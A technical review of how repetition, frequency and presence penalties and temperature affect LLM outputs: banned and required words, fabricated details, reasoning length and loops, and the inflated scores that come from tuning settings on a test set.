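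Quality scores can miss much of the harm a ban does to answers. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, told models to avoid a comma, the word "the" or other common features, without blocking any tokens. Llama-3.1-8B's average answer shrank from 685 tokens to 297 when it was told not to use commas. Across all the bans, a judge comparing the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side rated the restricted ones 23% less comprehensive. When it scored each answer separately, on a slightly different set of qualities, the drop was only 3.5%. If the *Antislop* judge also missed such losses, the bans in that paper could have reduced quality more than reported.

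Much of this loss seems avoidable. When Llama wrote an answer freely and then rewrote it to obey the ban, it kept 96% of the original length. Some bans can even help. Jehu-Appiah (2026), in *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, found that forbidding a few neutral filler words improved reasoning.

Names in fiction provide the clearest evidence that bans lead to invention. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) told each of 20 models not to use its own 20 most frequent names. The share of characters with a first name found in official registers fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. The new names were also repetitive. Gemma used "Hemlock" 44 times, and Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before, used "Zorvath" 78 times.

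The models were told to avoid these names, but blocking the names outright would also remove the models' favorite choices, so it could well have a similar effect. An invented name is harmless in a story but would be a fabrication in a news report. It is possible to avoid the favorites without producing so many invented names. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues had each model propose five sets of names and picked a set whose names had rarely come up before, repetition fell by 95%, and 44% of the English names were still in the register.

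Fixed lists of banned phrases also go out of date. *SlopBench* (2026) found that three of the best-known signs of AI text now appear no more often in current models' writing than in human writing. Em dashes had the largest gap between the two.

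## What does a repetition penalty do to forbidden words, needed words and facts?

In many engines, a repetition penalty treats the words of the prompt as if the model had already written them. The penalty therefore makes words listed in the prompt less likely to appear in the output, whether the prompt forbids or requires them. In one experiment, strong penalties nearly eliminated repetition from descriptions of videos but made the descriptions less accurate. No published study appears to have measured whether penalties cause nonwords.

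### When the penalty counts the prompt

According to Hugging Face's documentation, its repetition penalty counts prompt tokens by default for decoder-only models, the type that includes most large language models. In an example with a small, old model, the prompt is "I'm not going to", and without a penalty the model soon repeats "I'm going to be able to do that". With a penalty of 1.1, the second sentence begins "I'll just have to go out". When the same penalty excludes prompt tokens, the second sentence begins "I'm going to" again.

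Setting the repetition penalty to 1.1 in Hugging Face's transformers library gives the default version, which counts the prompt. The developers kept this default when they added an option to exclude the prompt. They also decided against adding a simple switch, according to the record of the change, *Allow Exclusion of Input IDs from RepetitionPenaltyLogitsProcessor*. To leave out the prompt, users have to build a custom version of the penalty and give it the prompt's length.

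Modular's *inference parameters* describes a repetition penalty on both prompt and output tokens as common in open-source engines. vLLM's repetition penalty covers both the prompt and the output, but its presence and frequency penalties cover only the output. NVIDIA's engine, TensorRT-LLM, has a setting for how many prompt tokens to ignore. The default is zero, which suggests that the engine normally counts the whole prompt.

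A repetition penalty that counts only the output can't stop a model from using a forbidden word, because it does nothing until the word has appeared once, and by then the rule is already broken. For the same reason, it does no harm to a required word that has to appear only once. A penalty that counts the prompt affects both kinds of word from the start.

In the pond example, suppose the prompt asks for a sentence that includes "swans", which raises the word's logit from 2 to 6 and its probability to 66%. But the word is also in the prompt, so a penalty of 1.2 lowers the logit to 5 and the probability to 42%. If the text has three independent chances to use the word, the risk of missing all three rises from 4% to 19%. If the prompt instead banned "ducks", the penalty would make the word less likely even if the model ignored the instruction.

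No experiment seems to have compared compliance with and without a penalty alone, so these effects are inferred from the formula. The closest evidence is the Italian Taboo experiment, but it used a penalty in all its runs with reasoning and in no others, so the two effects can't be separated. The penalty may also not affect a word named in the prompt, because the output may use a different token for it. If the prompt puts "ducks" in quotation marks, it probably contains the token without a leading space, while the output would normally use the one with a space.

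A stricter setting in Hugging Face's library blocks any sequence of n tokens from occurring twice. The documentation warns that with n = 2, an article about New York might name the city only once. For most models, the setting also counts sequences in the prompt. If the prompt then says "mention New York" and the name is two tokens, the output can't contain those two tokens in a row, so the model can't follow the instruction using the usual spelling.

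### Why the same penalty can be mild or severe

As the pond example showed, the repetition penalty changes a logit more the further it is from zero. Dividing a positive logit z by θ lowers it by z × (1 − 1/θ), which is a sixth of z when θ is 1.2. A logit of 12 falls by 2, a logit of 1 falls by 0.17, and a logit of 0 doesn't change.

The table shows two tokens. The first token's logit is always 2 higher than the second's, so it has 88% of the probability before any penalty. Only the first has appeared before. The last column shows a presence penalty of 0.5 for comparison.

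| Logits | First token, no penalty | Repetition penalty 1.2 | Presence penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 88% | 86% | 82% |
| 6 and 4 | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| 12 and 10 | 88% | 50% | 82% |
| 24 and 22 | 88% | 12% | 82% |

With logits of 12 and 10, the penalty makes the two tokens equally likely. With 1 and −1, it hardly matters.

Logits can vary this much within a single output. In Hugging Face's examples for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, the token that ends the output has a logit of 11.2 at the first step and 29.9 at the last. If that token had already appeared, a penalty of 1.2 would cut its odds by a factor of about 6 at the first step and about 150 at the last.

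After a long prompt, most of the plausible next tokens may already have appeared. The penalty then divides their positive logits by the same number, as temperature does, so among those tokens a penalty of 1.2 has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by 1.2. Tokens that have not appeared keep their full logits and become more likely relative to the used ones. For example, a new token with a logit of 17 starts with odds of 1 to 20 against a used token with a logit of 20. The penalty lowers the used token's logit to 16.7, which makes the new token the more likely of the two.

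### Needed words in grammar correction

Grammar correction is a good test of a repetition penalty that also applies to words in the prompt, because the prompt contains the faulty text and the answer should reuse most of its words. Staruch and Graliński (2026), in *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction*, ran three models in vLLM with greedy decoding and penalties from 0.90 to 1.10. Values below 1 encourage repetition.

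Precision is the share of a model's changes that match the reference corrections, and recall is the share of the needed changes that the model made. The table gives precision followed by recall, in percent, on an English benchmark. These versions of the models had extra training on grammar correction.

| Model | 0.95 | 1.00 (no penalty) | 1.05 | 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 / 59.6 | 69.6 / 65.0 | 62.2 / 68.1 | 48.7 / 69.0 |
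| Gemma2-9B | 76.4 / 68.0 | 74.8 / 72.5 | 68.1 / 74.2 | 57.2 / 74.0 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 74.2 / 57.8 | 72.9 / 69.7 | 57.3 / 72.7 | 30.3 / 67.3 |

A small penalty made the models change more of the text. They found a few more of the errors but also changed many words they should have left alone. From these figures, a penalty of 1.10 roughly doubled the number of unsupported changes for Gemma and multiplied it by six for EuroLLM. The commonly suggested value of 1.2 is twice as far above 1.

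Different logit levels could explain the large difference between models, but Staruch and Graliński did not report the logits. They found that models with the extra training usually reacted more sharply to the penalty, and they suggest that the training changed the size or spread of the logits. Removing the instructions from the prompt made little difference to these models, so the effect came mainly from the text they had to correct.

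An unsupported change isn't always an error. One source sentence compares "the criminal life to the life of the hard working person". With a penalty of 1.1, the model wrote "the criminal lifestyle with that of the hardworking person", which is good English but replaces words that were already correct. Such replacements would matter more to someone who had asked the model to keep certain terms.

Rewarding repetition can also introduce errors. A learner wrote that "almost older people can not use internet", and without a penalty the model changed "almost" to "most". With a penalty of 0.95, it kept "almost" and wrote "almost all", a stronger claim than "most". Even so, a value below 1 gave the best score in all 27 combinations of model, training and language in the main comparison, which used a score that weights precision more heavily than recall.

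The same mechanism could affect summaries and answers about documents, because the names and numbers they need are also in the prompt. For such tasks, Hugging Face offers an inverse penalty, which makes prompt tokens more likely and is meant to reduce hallucination. Its own example shows how this can fail. Given the prompt "Alice and Bob. The third member's name was", a small model continues with "not mentioned". With the inverse penalty at 1.2, it fabricates an answer using a name from the prompt, stating twice that the third member's name was Bob.

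### Fewer loops, less accurate descriptions

In *VIDEOSTF*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe videos and often repeat themselves. They counted a description as repetitive if any five-token sequence occurred more than once. In their most detailed penalty test, one 7-billion-parameter model described 800 videos. CLIPScore measures how well the text matches the images. For the last column, a separate language model answered questions about some of the videos using only the descriptions.

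| Setting | Repetitive descriptions | Distinct content words | CLIPScore | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no penalty | 61% | 72 | 0.2323 | 63.9% |
| Sampling, no penalty | 60% | 78 | 0.2295 | 64.1% |
| Sampling, penalty 1.1 | 50% | 85 | 0.2284 | 62.3% |
| Sampling, penalty 1.2 | 36% | 105 | 0.2261 | 61.2% |
| Sampling, penalty 1.3 | 10% | 121 | 0.2196 | 59.5% |

Compared with greedy decoding, a penalty of 1.2 reduced repetition from 61% to 36% and lowered CLIPScore by 2.7%. A penalty of 1.3 reduced repetition to 10% and lowered CLIPScore by 5.5%. But the penalized runs also used temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. Compared with sampling at those settings without a penalty, CLIPScore fell by 1.5% and 4.3%, so sampling caused some of the loss.

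Sampling alone did almost nothing to prevent repetition. It even increased the share of descriptions that ran to the length limit, from 12% to 20%. A repetition penalty of 1.2 reduced that share to zero.

With a repetition penalty of 1.3, the descriptions stayed about the same length but had 56% more distinct content words than with sampling alone. Some of the added words could have been synonyms or real details that the repetition had crowded out, but others were wrong. For one video, greedy decoding produced a 432-word description that included "in the black shirt" 13 times. With a penalty of 1.3, the model wrote 417 words without repeating itself, but added groceries and a phone that were not in the video.

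That is a single example, and Cao and colleagues did not count invented objects across the whole set. The drop in correct answers, from 64.1% to 59.5%, is better evidence that the descriptions became less useful, but it could reflect either false details or missing ones. At a penalty of 1.3, a model much less prone to repetition lost a similar share of its CLIPScore (4.5%), and its descriptions became 48% longer. The penalty can therefore do harm even when there is little repetition to remove.

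A standard benchmark would not have shown any of these effects. On multiple-choice questions and questions with answers of two or three words, the model gave exactly the same answers at every penalty strength. Cao and colleagues explain that such answers are too short to repeat anything. The identical answers also suggest that the penalty in their setup did not count the prompt. The prompt normally contains the option letters, so a penalty that counted them would have changed their odds and probably altered at least a few of the sampled answers.

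### How a penalty changes the best temperature

In an older experiment, a frequency penalty reversed the effect of temperature on errors. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, introduced Scarecrow, a method in which ten people mark the errors in each paragraph. They tested short news paragraphs by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at four temperatures from 0 to 1 and four values of top-p, with a frequency penalty of either 0 or 1.

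Dou and colleagues found that the penalty reduced errors at every temperature and top-p they tried. Greedy decoding went from producing the most errors without the penalty, more than the much smaller GPT-2 XL produced at temperature 1, to producing the fewest with it.

Their results by type of error help explain the reversal. Without a penalty, lower temperatures led to more redundant text, while higher temperatures made the model stray from the subject more often. The penalty presumably removed much of the redundancy, and with it the main disadvantage of a low temperature. Advice about temperature based on tests without a penalty may therefore be wrong for someone who uses one.

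The best GPT-3 text probably had around five times as many real errors as text by people. Readers marked about the same number of errors in each, but when one of the researchers checked a sample of the marks, about 48% of those on GPT-3's text were real errors, compared with 9% of those on human text.

The experiment provides little evidence about facts, because the comparison with and without the penalty combines false statements with redundancy, grammar and other errors. The paragraphs were also only 80 to 145 tokens long, and the results may not apply to longer texts because a frequency penalty grows each time a token is repeated. In a long article, "the" could easily appear 60 times, and a penalty strength of 1 would then subtract 60 from its logit.

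### Byte-level models and penalties in training

Repetition penalties depend on whether a token has already appeared, which is not informative in models with very small vocabularies. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model so that each token was a single byte, roughly one letter of English or a third of a Chinese character. The vocabulary shrank from 248,320 entries to 384. The new model often repeated itself, with 46% of its answers containing a repeated sequence of eight tokens.

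Presence and frequency penalties had no effect on the repetition. Zhang and colleagues explain that nearly every common byte appears within a few steps, so the penalties lower all their scores together and the probabilities stay the same.

This explanation works well for the presence penalty but less well for the frequency penalty. The letter "e" is far more common than "z", so a frequency penalty would lower its score much more, and over a long text this should interfere with spelling. Perhaps the penalties were too weak to do so. Zhang and colleagues don't report the penalties' strengths or any measurements, and the finding comes partly from earlier pilot models.

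Looking for repeated sequences is more promising than looking for repeated single bytes, but blocking them would also fail, because it would have interfered with 41% of the steps in normal text. Zhang and colleagues instead used the detector only to stop a loop once it had begun. vLLM has a similar option that ends the output when a sequence has repeated a chosen number of times. This option doesn't alter any logits, so it can't push the model towards a wrong word, but it can leave the answer unfinished.

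*Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (Fan, Ma and Li, 2027) reports a different problem when the training objective itself penalizes repetition. The model switched to rare tokens, which avoided the penalty but fragmented the output. Measured repetition fell, but the text got worse. The paper gives no figures for this and does not count nonwords.

Fan and colleagues calculated the correction separately, so that the model could not learn to evade it, and added it to the logits as a fixed adjustment. They tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model deliberately trained until its output became repetitive. Without the correction, 7.3% of the token pairs in the output were repeats, and the strongest version of the correction reduced this to zero. They say the text kept its quality, but their published measurements cover only repetition and variety, on four prompts.

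A penalty applied only during sampling doesn't change the model, so the model can't learn to evade it. But it still raises the relative probability of rare tokens, because they are the least likely to have appeared already.

### Could a penalty produce nonwords?

None of these experiments counted nonwords. The video experiment found less accurate descriptions and one clear case of invented objects, but the words for those objects, "groceries" and "phones", are ordinary. The training result is the closest evidence, because fragmented text made of rare tokens could well contain nonwords. But it is an inference that an ordinary repetition penalty would produce them.

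The inference has a plausible mechanism. Many words share endings, and once an ending has appeared, the penalty lowers its logit each time a later word requires it. In the "oceanic" example, suppose "ic" has a logit of 20 after "ocean", which puts "s" at about 15.4. Suppose also that "ic" has appeared earlier in the text, perhaps in "Atlantic", but "s" and the other tokens have not.

| Repetition penalty | Probability of "ic" | Probability of "s" | Other tokens |
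|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (off) | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| 1.1 | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| 1.2 | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| 1.3 | 24% | 25% | 51% |

At a penalty of 1.3, even greedy decoding picks "s" and writes "oceans" where the sentence needs "oceanic". The model may then add "ic" and produce "oceansic". Truncation would not reliably prevent this. At a penalty of 1.2, min-p with p = 0.1 removes most of the other tokens but keeps "s", because the penalty has raised the probability of "s" to more than a tenth of that of "ic". Without the penalty, min-p would have removed "s".

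The example depends on a high logit. If "ic" had a logit of 5 instead, a penalty of 1.2 would lower its probability only from 97% to about 93%. The effect would also be weaker if "s" had already appeared, since the penalty would then lower both tokens' logits.

This possibility matters for the Spelling Bee experiment, which ran the Qwen models with a penalty of 1.2. A list of English words repeats endings such as "ing" and "ed", so the penalty may have caused some of the models' nonwords. It may also have prevented the models from repeating answers. Running the same puzzles with the penalty off would separate its effect from the models' own spelling errors.

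## Do these settings shorten a model's reasoning?

In the most direct test, on a model that reasons at length, changing the temperature or adding a mild repetition penalty barely changed the length of its reasoning. The settings matter more for models that get stuck in loops, because a higher temperature can shorten their reasoning on average. Strong repetition penalties can also cause loops.

A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives a final answer. This working, called the reasoning trace, can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and each token takes time and money to generate.

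### What determines the length

A reasoning trace ends when the sampler draws a special token, the end marker, or when the engine reaches a length limit. The end marker is usually plausible at only a few points, such as just after the model has stated an answer. The most likely alternative there is often a word like "Wait", which begins another round of checking.

Suppose such a point comes every 500 tokens, and only these two tokens are possible. If the end marker has probability e, the trace has 1/e rounds on average. The table compares a model that usually stops with one that usually continues.

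| Temperature | Average length, e = 80% at T = 1 | Average length, e = 20% at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 500 | never ends |
| 0.6 | 550 | 5,500 |
| 1.0 | 625 | 2,500 |
| 1.2 | 660 | 2,100 |

A lower temperature shortens the first model's reasoning but lengthens the second's, so there is no reason to expect it to have the same effect on all models.

Training can move a model from the first column to the second. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to revise its own work. They tracked its probabilities on a fixed set of wrong solutions. Over 200 training steps, the model's probability of ending the text after a wrong solution fell from 93% to 26%. At points where a word such as "Wait" had come next, the probability of that word rose from 30% to 77%. The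 average response grew from 3,922 to 18,225 tokens, and accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 20% to 65%.

Loops are another cause of long traces. Suppose a model is repeating a passage and, at temperature 1, has a 0.1% chance of breaking the loop at each token. The loop then lasts 1,000 tokens on average at that temperature, about 19,000 at 0.7 and about a million at 0.5. With greedy decoding it never ends. Truncation can also make a loop permanent, because top-p 0.95 would exclude the tokens that break it in this example. Real loops may be easier to leave, since the model may be less certain at some steps.

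The length limit also affects the average trace length. If 90% of traces take 5,000 tokens and 10% loop until they reach a limit of 32,000, the average is 7,700. Lowering the limit to 8,000 reduces the average to 5,300, although normal reasoning hasn't changed. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) found that short limits can hide loops in this way. When the limit was raised from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, a heavily compressed model wrote much longer traces but hardly became more accurate, while the uncompressed version did become more accurate.

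### Temperature and penalty sweeps on Qwen3-8B

In principle, a repetition penalty should shorten reasoning, because it lowers the logits of words that recur throughout a trace, such as "Wait" and "so", but not that of the end marker, which appears only once. Suppose "Wait" has a logit of 20 at a stopping point and the end marker has 18, which gives the end marker a probability of 12%. If "Wait" has already appeared, a penalty of 1.1 lowers its logit to 18.2, and the end marker's probability rises to 45%. With the same odds at every stopping point, the model would end its reasoning at about the second one on average, instead of the eighth.

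Yin and colleagues varied both settings on their trained version of Qwen3-8B and found no similar effect. The model answered each of 120 problems from four mathematics competitions 12 times, with top-p at 0.8 and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. They switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so each response included the working, and the measured lengths cover both the working and the answer.

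| Temperature | Repetition penalty | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.00 (off) | 64.4% | 17,823 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 (off) | 64.3% | 17,895 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 (off) | 66.0% | 17,561 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 (off) | 65.4% | 17,631 |
| 1.0 | 1.02 | 66.7% | 17,767 |
| 1.0 | 1.08 | 67.2% | 17,173 |
| 1.0 | 1.10 | 66.4% | 17,189 |

Doubling the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 changed the average response length by about 1%. The strongest penalty shortened responses by 2%, but the weakest lengthened them by 1%. The individual competitions don't show a consistent trend in length either. A temperature of 0.6 gave the shortest responses on one and the longest on two others. Length depended far more on the problems, and the hardest competition took about 5,600 more tokens per response than the easiest. With 1,440 responses per setting, differences of one or two points in accuracy could easily be chance.

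The penalty may have had little effect because a long response soon contains nearly every common token. The penalty then acts much like a slightly higher temperature, as it does after a long prompt, and a change of that kind made little difference in the temperature sweep. The end marker should still have gained an advantage because it had not yet appeared in the response, but in Qwen's chat format the same marker also ends the user's message, so a penalty that counted the prompt would have lowered its logit too. The low top-p probably also left only one token at many steps, where neither setting could change the choice.

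These results cover one model with unusual training, and penalties no higher than 1.10. Yin and colleagues didn't report how many responses hit the limit in each run. A setting could have made loops rarer but normal reasoning longer, leaving the average about the same.

### When a higher temperature shortens reasoning

The effect of temperature was much larger in a model that often looped. Alimaskina and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models in ready-made versions that store each weight in 2 bits instead of 16. Generating each token then takes fewer resources, but the compression damages the model. They compared greedy decoding with temperature 0.6, the value that Qwen's developers recommend. The accuracies match their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They counted a loop when the same sequence of 20 tokens appeared at least four times in a short stretch of text.

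| Compressed model | Temperature | Accuracy | Traces with loops | Traces at the limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 (greedy) | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 10,248 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 (greedy) | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 30,140 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 28,814 |

The higher temperature cut the 32-billion-parameter model's average length by 29%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gain in accuracy could be chance, but the drop in loops is too large to be chance. The smaller model looped on nearly every problem at both temperatures. Without compression, the two models solved 93% and 92% of the problems.

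The 32B model's average fell because fewer traces ran to the token limit, not because the model needed fewer tokens to solve a problem. The 8B figures imply that a trace that reached the limit had about 30,700 tokens. If the same was true of the 32B model, its finished traces averaged roughly 3,000 tokens with greedy decoding and 3,800 at temperature 0.6. They were probably longer at 0.6 because they included some harder problems that had ended in loops with greedy decoding.

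Uncompressed models can loop at low temperatures too. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Amplify Adjacent Token Differences*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on long reasoning traces written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. They tested several versions on competition problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. At lower temperatures, more outputs exceeded the 16,000-token limit and accuracy was lower. The best results came at 0.6 to 0.8. In their main experiments, which used a temperature of 0.6 and a 32,000-token limit, more than 80% of the outputs that exceeded the limit repeated text exactly. The others repeatedly checked the same step or cycled through the same few steps in different words, which a search for repeated text would miss.

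In Arthur (2026), *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, larger models also looped occasionally. On 160 short puzzles about everyday situations, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced more extremely long traces with greedy decoding than with sampling. For gpt-oss-20b, the standard deviation of trace length across puzzles was 2,801 tokens with greedy decoding and 224 with sampling. That comparison exaggerates the difference because Arthur averaged 25 sampled runs for each puzzle but used only one greedy run, and averaging would have reduced the spread even if sampling had no effect on loops.

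In a small test, sampling lengthened the text written by a model not trained as a reasoning model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, had Llama 3.1 8B write out its steps on 60 mathematics problems. Switching from greedy decoding to temperature 0.6 increased the average length by 20%, from 2,043 to 2,445, while accuracy fell from 66.7% to 60.0%. The same switch shortened the average by 3%, from 2,800 to 2,724, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and tested on a set of planning puzzles.

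The Llama result fits the first column of the table of stopping points. If the end marker is usually the top-ranked token when it becomes plausible, greedy decoding stops at the first opportunity, while sampling sometimes continues. A model that tends to loop is closer to the second column. This explanation is tentative because Li, Yang and colleagues didn't measure the end marker's probability in this test, and the drop in accuracy was only four problems.

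### Strong penalties and the Lempel-Ziv penalty

The standard penalties for stopping loops work poorly on long reasoning. Ginart and colleagues tested them on two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The tasks were competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with a limit of 24,000 tokens.

The frequency penalty failed badly even at low strengths, probably because it keeps growing over such long texts. Ginart and colleagues describe a resulting loop in which the model repeats one token until the penalty on it becomes too large, then starts repeating another.

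The repetition penalty did better because it doesn't grow with each use, but up to about 4% of outputs still looped at low temperatures, depending on the model and the task. Raising the penalty did not solve the problem. At 1.5, the highest value tested, more than half of QwQ-32B's outputs on the science questions looped.

Ginart and colleagues designed an alternative, the LZ penalty, based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods that gzip uses. A compressor of this kind replaces a repeated passage with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repeated text takes fewer bits to store. The LZ penalty estimates how many extra bits each candidate token would need and adds a multiple of that number to its logit:

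z → z + α × (extra bits)

They set α to 0.15 and compared the last 32 tokens with the 512 before them. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the formula gives these approximate values:

| Candidate token | Extra bits | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Does not appear in the 512-token window | 17 | +2.5 |
| Last appeared 256 tokens back | 8 | +1.2 |
| Last appeared 64 tokens back | 6 | +0.9 |
| Would extend a 20-token repeat from 100 tokens back | −0.9 | −0.1 |

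The logit of a token that would continue a long repeat falls by 2.7 relative to that of a completely new token, which cuts its relative odds by a factor of about 15. A common word that appeared recently in a different context is penalized much less. Tokens beyond the window have no effect, so the penalty can't build up over a long trace as the frequency penalty does.

With the LZ penalty, both models had almost no loops, even with greedy decoding, and their accuracy did not fall. However, the test for loops included searching for a string that occurred at least 20 times. A loop with a cycle of more than 1,200 tokens couldn't repeat that often within the limit, so the test may have missed it. The penalty would also miss such a loop, because the earlier copy would be outside its window.

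Ginart and colleagues reported accuracy and loops but not average length, so the number of tokens saved is unknown. They did not count nonwords either. The LZ penalty gives its largest bonus to tokens that have not appeared recently, including rare word fragments. Their truncation settings, top-k 40 and top-p 0.95, would probably have removed most of the fragments that did not fit the context.

### What shorter reasoning can lose

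Cutting reasoning short can greatly reduce accuracy when the model is still making progress. Yin and colleagues took the responses that had scored 66.0%, which averaged 17,561 tokens, and cut them off at fixed lengths. Accuracy fell to 52.0% with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and to 28.5% with about 8,000. When they added a short instruction to continue reasoning shortly before the limit, the scores rose to 57.6% and 35.1%, so part of the loss came from how the responses ended.

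In tests by Alimaskina and colleagues, stopping compressed models when they began to loop shortened their reasoning and raised their accuracy. A program returned the answer if one had already appeared, and otherwise started again with the uncompressed model. On MATH-500, this raised the 32B model's accuracy from 65.0% to 73.2% and the 8B model's from 17.2% to 74.2%, though much of the 8B model's improvement presumably came from the uncompressed model. Across eight combinations of model and benchmark where compression had made reasoning unstable, the average trace shrank from 12,222 tokens to 949.

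Some text outside loops is also unnecessary. Li, Yang and colleagues used the internal activity of several models to estimate when each had settled on the correct answer. In each of 1,733 traces, they took one later step that hardly changed this estimate and replaced it with text from another trace. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Replacing a random step elsewhere in the trace lowered it by 2.1 points. A sampler has no such estimate, so a penalty on "Wait" discourages useful corrections as much as pointless checks.

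Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), whom Yin and colleagues cite, report that removing "wait" and similar tokens makes reasoning more efficient. As with any blocked word, though, the model may use a substitute, starting another round of checking with "Hmm" or "But" instead of "Wait".

Hesitation words can also serve as a signal to stop. Alimaskina and colleagues tried a detector based on them with the compressed 32B model, and it raised accuracy from 65% to 69%. Accuracy was 73% with the detector that looked for repeated text, so repetition seems to have been a better sign of trouble in this model.

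The reverse experiment suggests that adding "Wait" does little by itself to improve accuracy. Yin and colleagues took a version of Qwen3-8B trained with an earlier method and added "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, until each response had 16,384 tokens. This more than tripled the length of the responses but raised accuracy only from 30.3% to 30.8%. Their own training method raised both the probability of "Wait" and accuracy, presumably because the model also learned to use the extra rounds of reasoning to correct its mistakes.

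Training can shorten reasoning without obvious harm, but only if it preserves those corrections. Yin and colleagues also had the model rewrite its own responses more concisely, then trained it on the rewrites that were shorter and reached the correct answer. This shortened the 8B model's average response by 8%, from 19,046 to 17,561 tokens, with no loss of accuracy. When they trained the model on the short rewrites alone, its responses shrank to 1,116 tokens and its accuracy fell to 2.4%.

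### What developers recommend

Developers of open reasoning models generally advise against greedy decoding. Arthur gives the recommended temperature as 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 and 1.0 for gpt-oss-20b, all released in 2025. Ginart and colleagues used the developers' recommended top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 40 for QwQ-32B. The evidence on loops supports avoiding greedy decoding, at least for models prone to loops. Temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 gave almost the same length in Qwen3-8B, so the evidence doesn't support raising the temperature further to save tokens.

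Some hosted models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in its reasoning mode, don't offer the choice. Users may instead be able to set a reasoning budget or an effort level, which controls length more directly. Arthur found that higher effort improved accuracy on the hardest third of the puzzles, so a lower setting can reduce accuracy on hard problems.

### Reasoning length and rules about words

None of these experiments tested whether models follow rules about words, so they don't show that shortening a reasoning trace through temperature or penalties lowers compliance. In the Italian Taboo experiment, gpt-oss-20b obeyed the instruction more often with reasoning than without it, but the experiment turned reasoning off rather than shortening it.

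Ending the trace early could make the answer better or worse. A model that uses its trace to check a draft against a list of required words might leave a missing word uncorrected. But if the model would otherwise loop until the limit, stopping the loop gives it a chance to write an answer.

A penalty could also affect compliance without changing the length of the trace. The trace comes before the answer in the same output, so a penalty on output tokens would normally count the words in it. If the user asks for a sentence with "swans" and the trace mentions the word ten times, a frequency penalty of 0.5 has already subtracted 5 from the word's logit when the answer begins, so the model would be less likely to use it. If the user instead forbids "ducks" and the trace repeats that word, the same penalty would make the model more likely to comply. To separate these effects from those of length,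 an experiment would have to apply the penalty to the trace and the answer separately and record compliance in each case.

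## Can a score won by tuning these settings be trusted?

When someone tries many settings on a test and reports the best result, that score is usually too high. The error can easily be larger than the real differences between settings, many of which are only a few percentage points. The result also depends on the metric, the random seed and the software that runs the model. Rerunning the winning setting on new test items gives a much more reliable score.

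### Why the best of many settings looks too good

Suppose a test has 200 items, and a model gets each one right with a probability of 50%, whatever the settings. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

Suppose someone tries 20 settings that all have a true score of 50% and reports the highest measured score. If the errors are independent, that score will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or 6.6 points, too high. They would report about 56.6% for a setting that is no better than the other 19.

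The table shows this inflation for other numbers of settings and test items, again with a true accuracy of 50%.

| Settings tried | 30 items | 200 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1 points | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 10.6 points | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 17.0 points | 6.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 22.9 points | 8.9 points | 2.8 points |

In practice, the errors are not independent, because people normally run every setting on the same items. A test that happens to contain easy items raises all the scores together and gives no setting an advantage. If pᵢ is the chance of getting item i right, the variance of a single result has two parts:

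p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ across items + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part comes from the choice of items, which all the settings share. Only the second part, the luck of each run, can make one of several equally good settings look better than the others. For example, if the model has a 90% chance on half the items and a 10% chance on the rest, the total variance of 0.25 splits into 0.16 and 0.09. The luck of each run gives a standard error of √(0.09 / 200), or 2.1 points, and the best of 20 settings looks 4.0 points too good instead of 6.6. If the model always got the same items right under every setting, the best score would not be inflated.

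Testing every setting on the same items doesn't make the comparison reliable if different settings suit different items. One temperature may beat the others on the 200 test items but do no better than them on another 200. Repeating the runs with new seeds would not reveal this, because that temperature really does work better on the original items.

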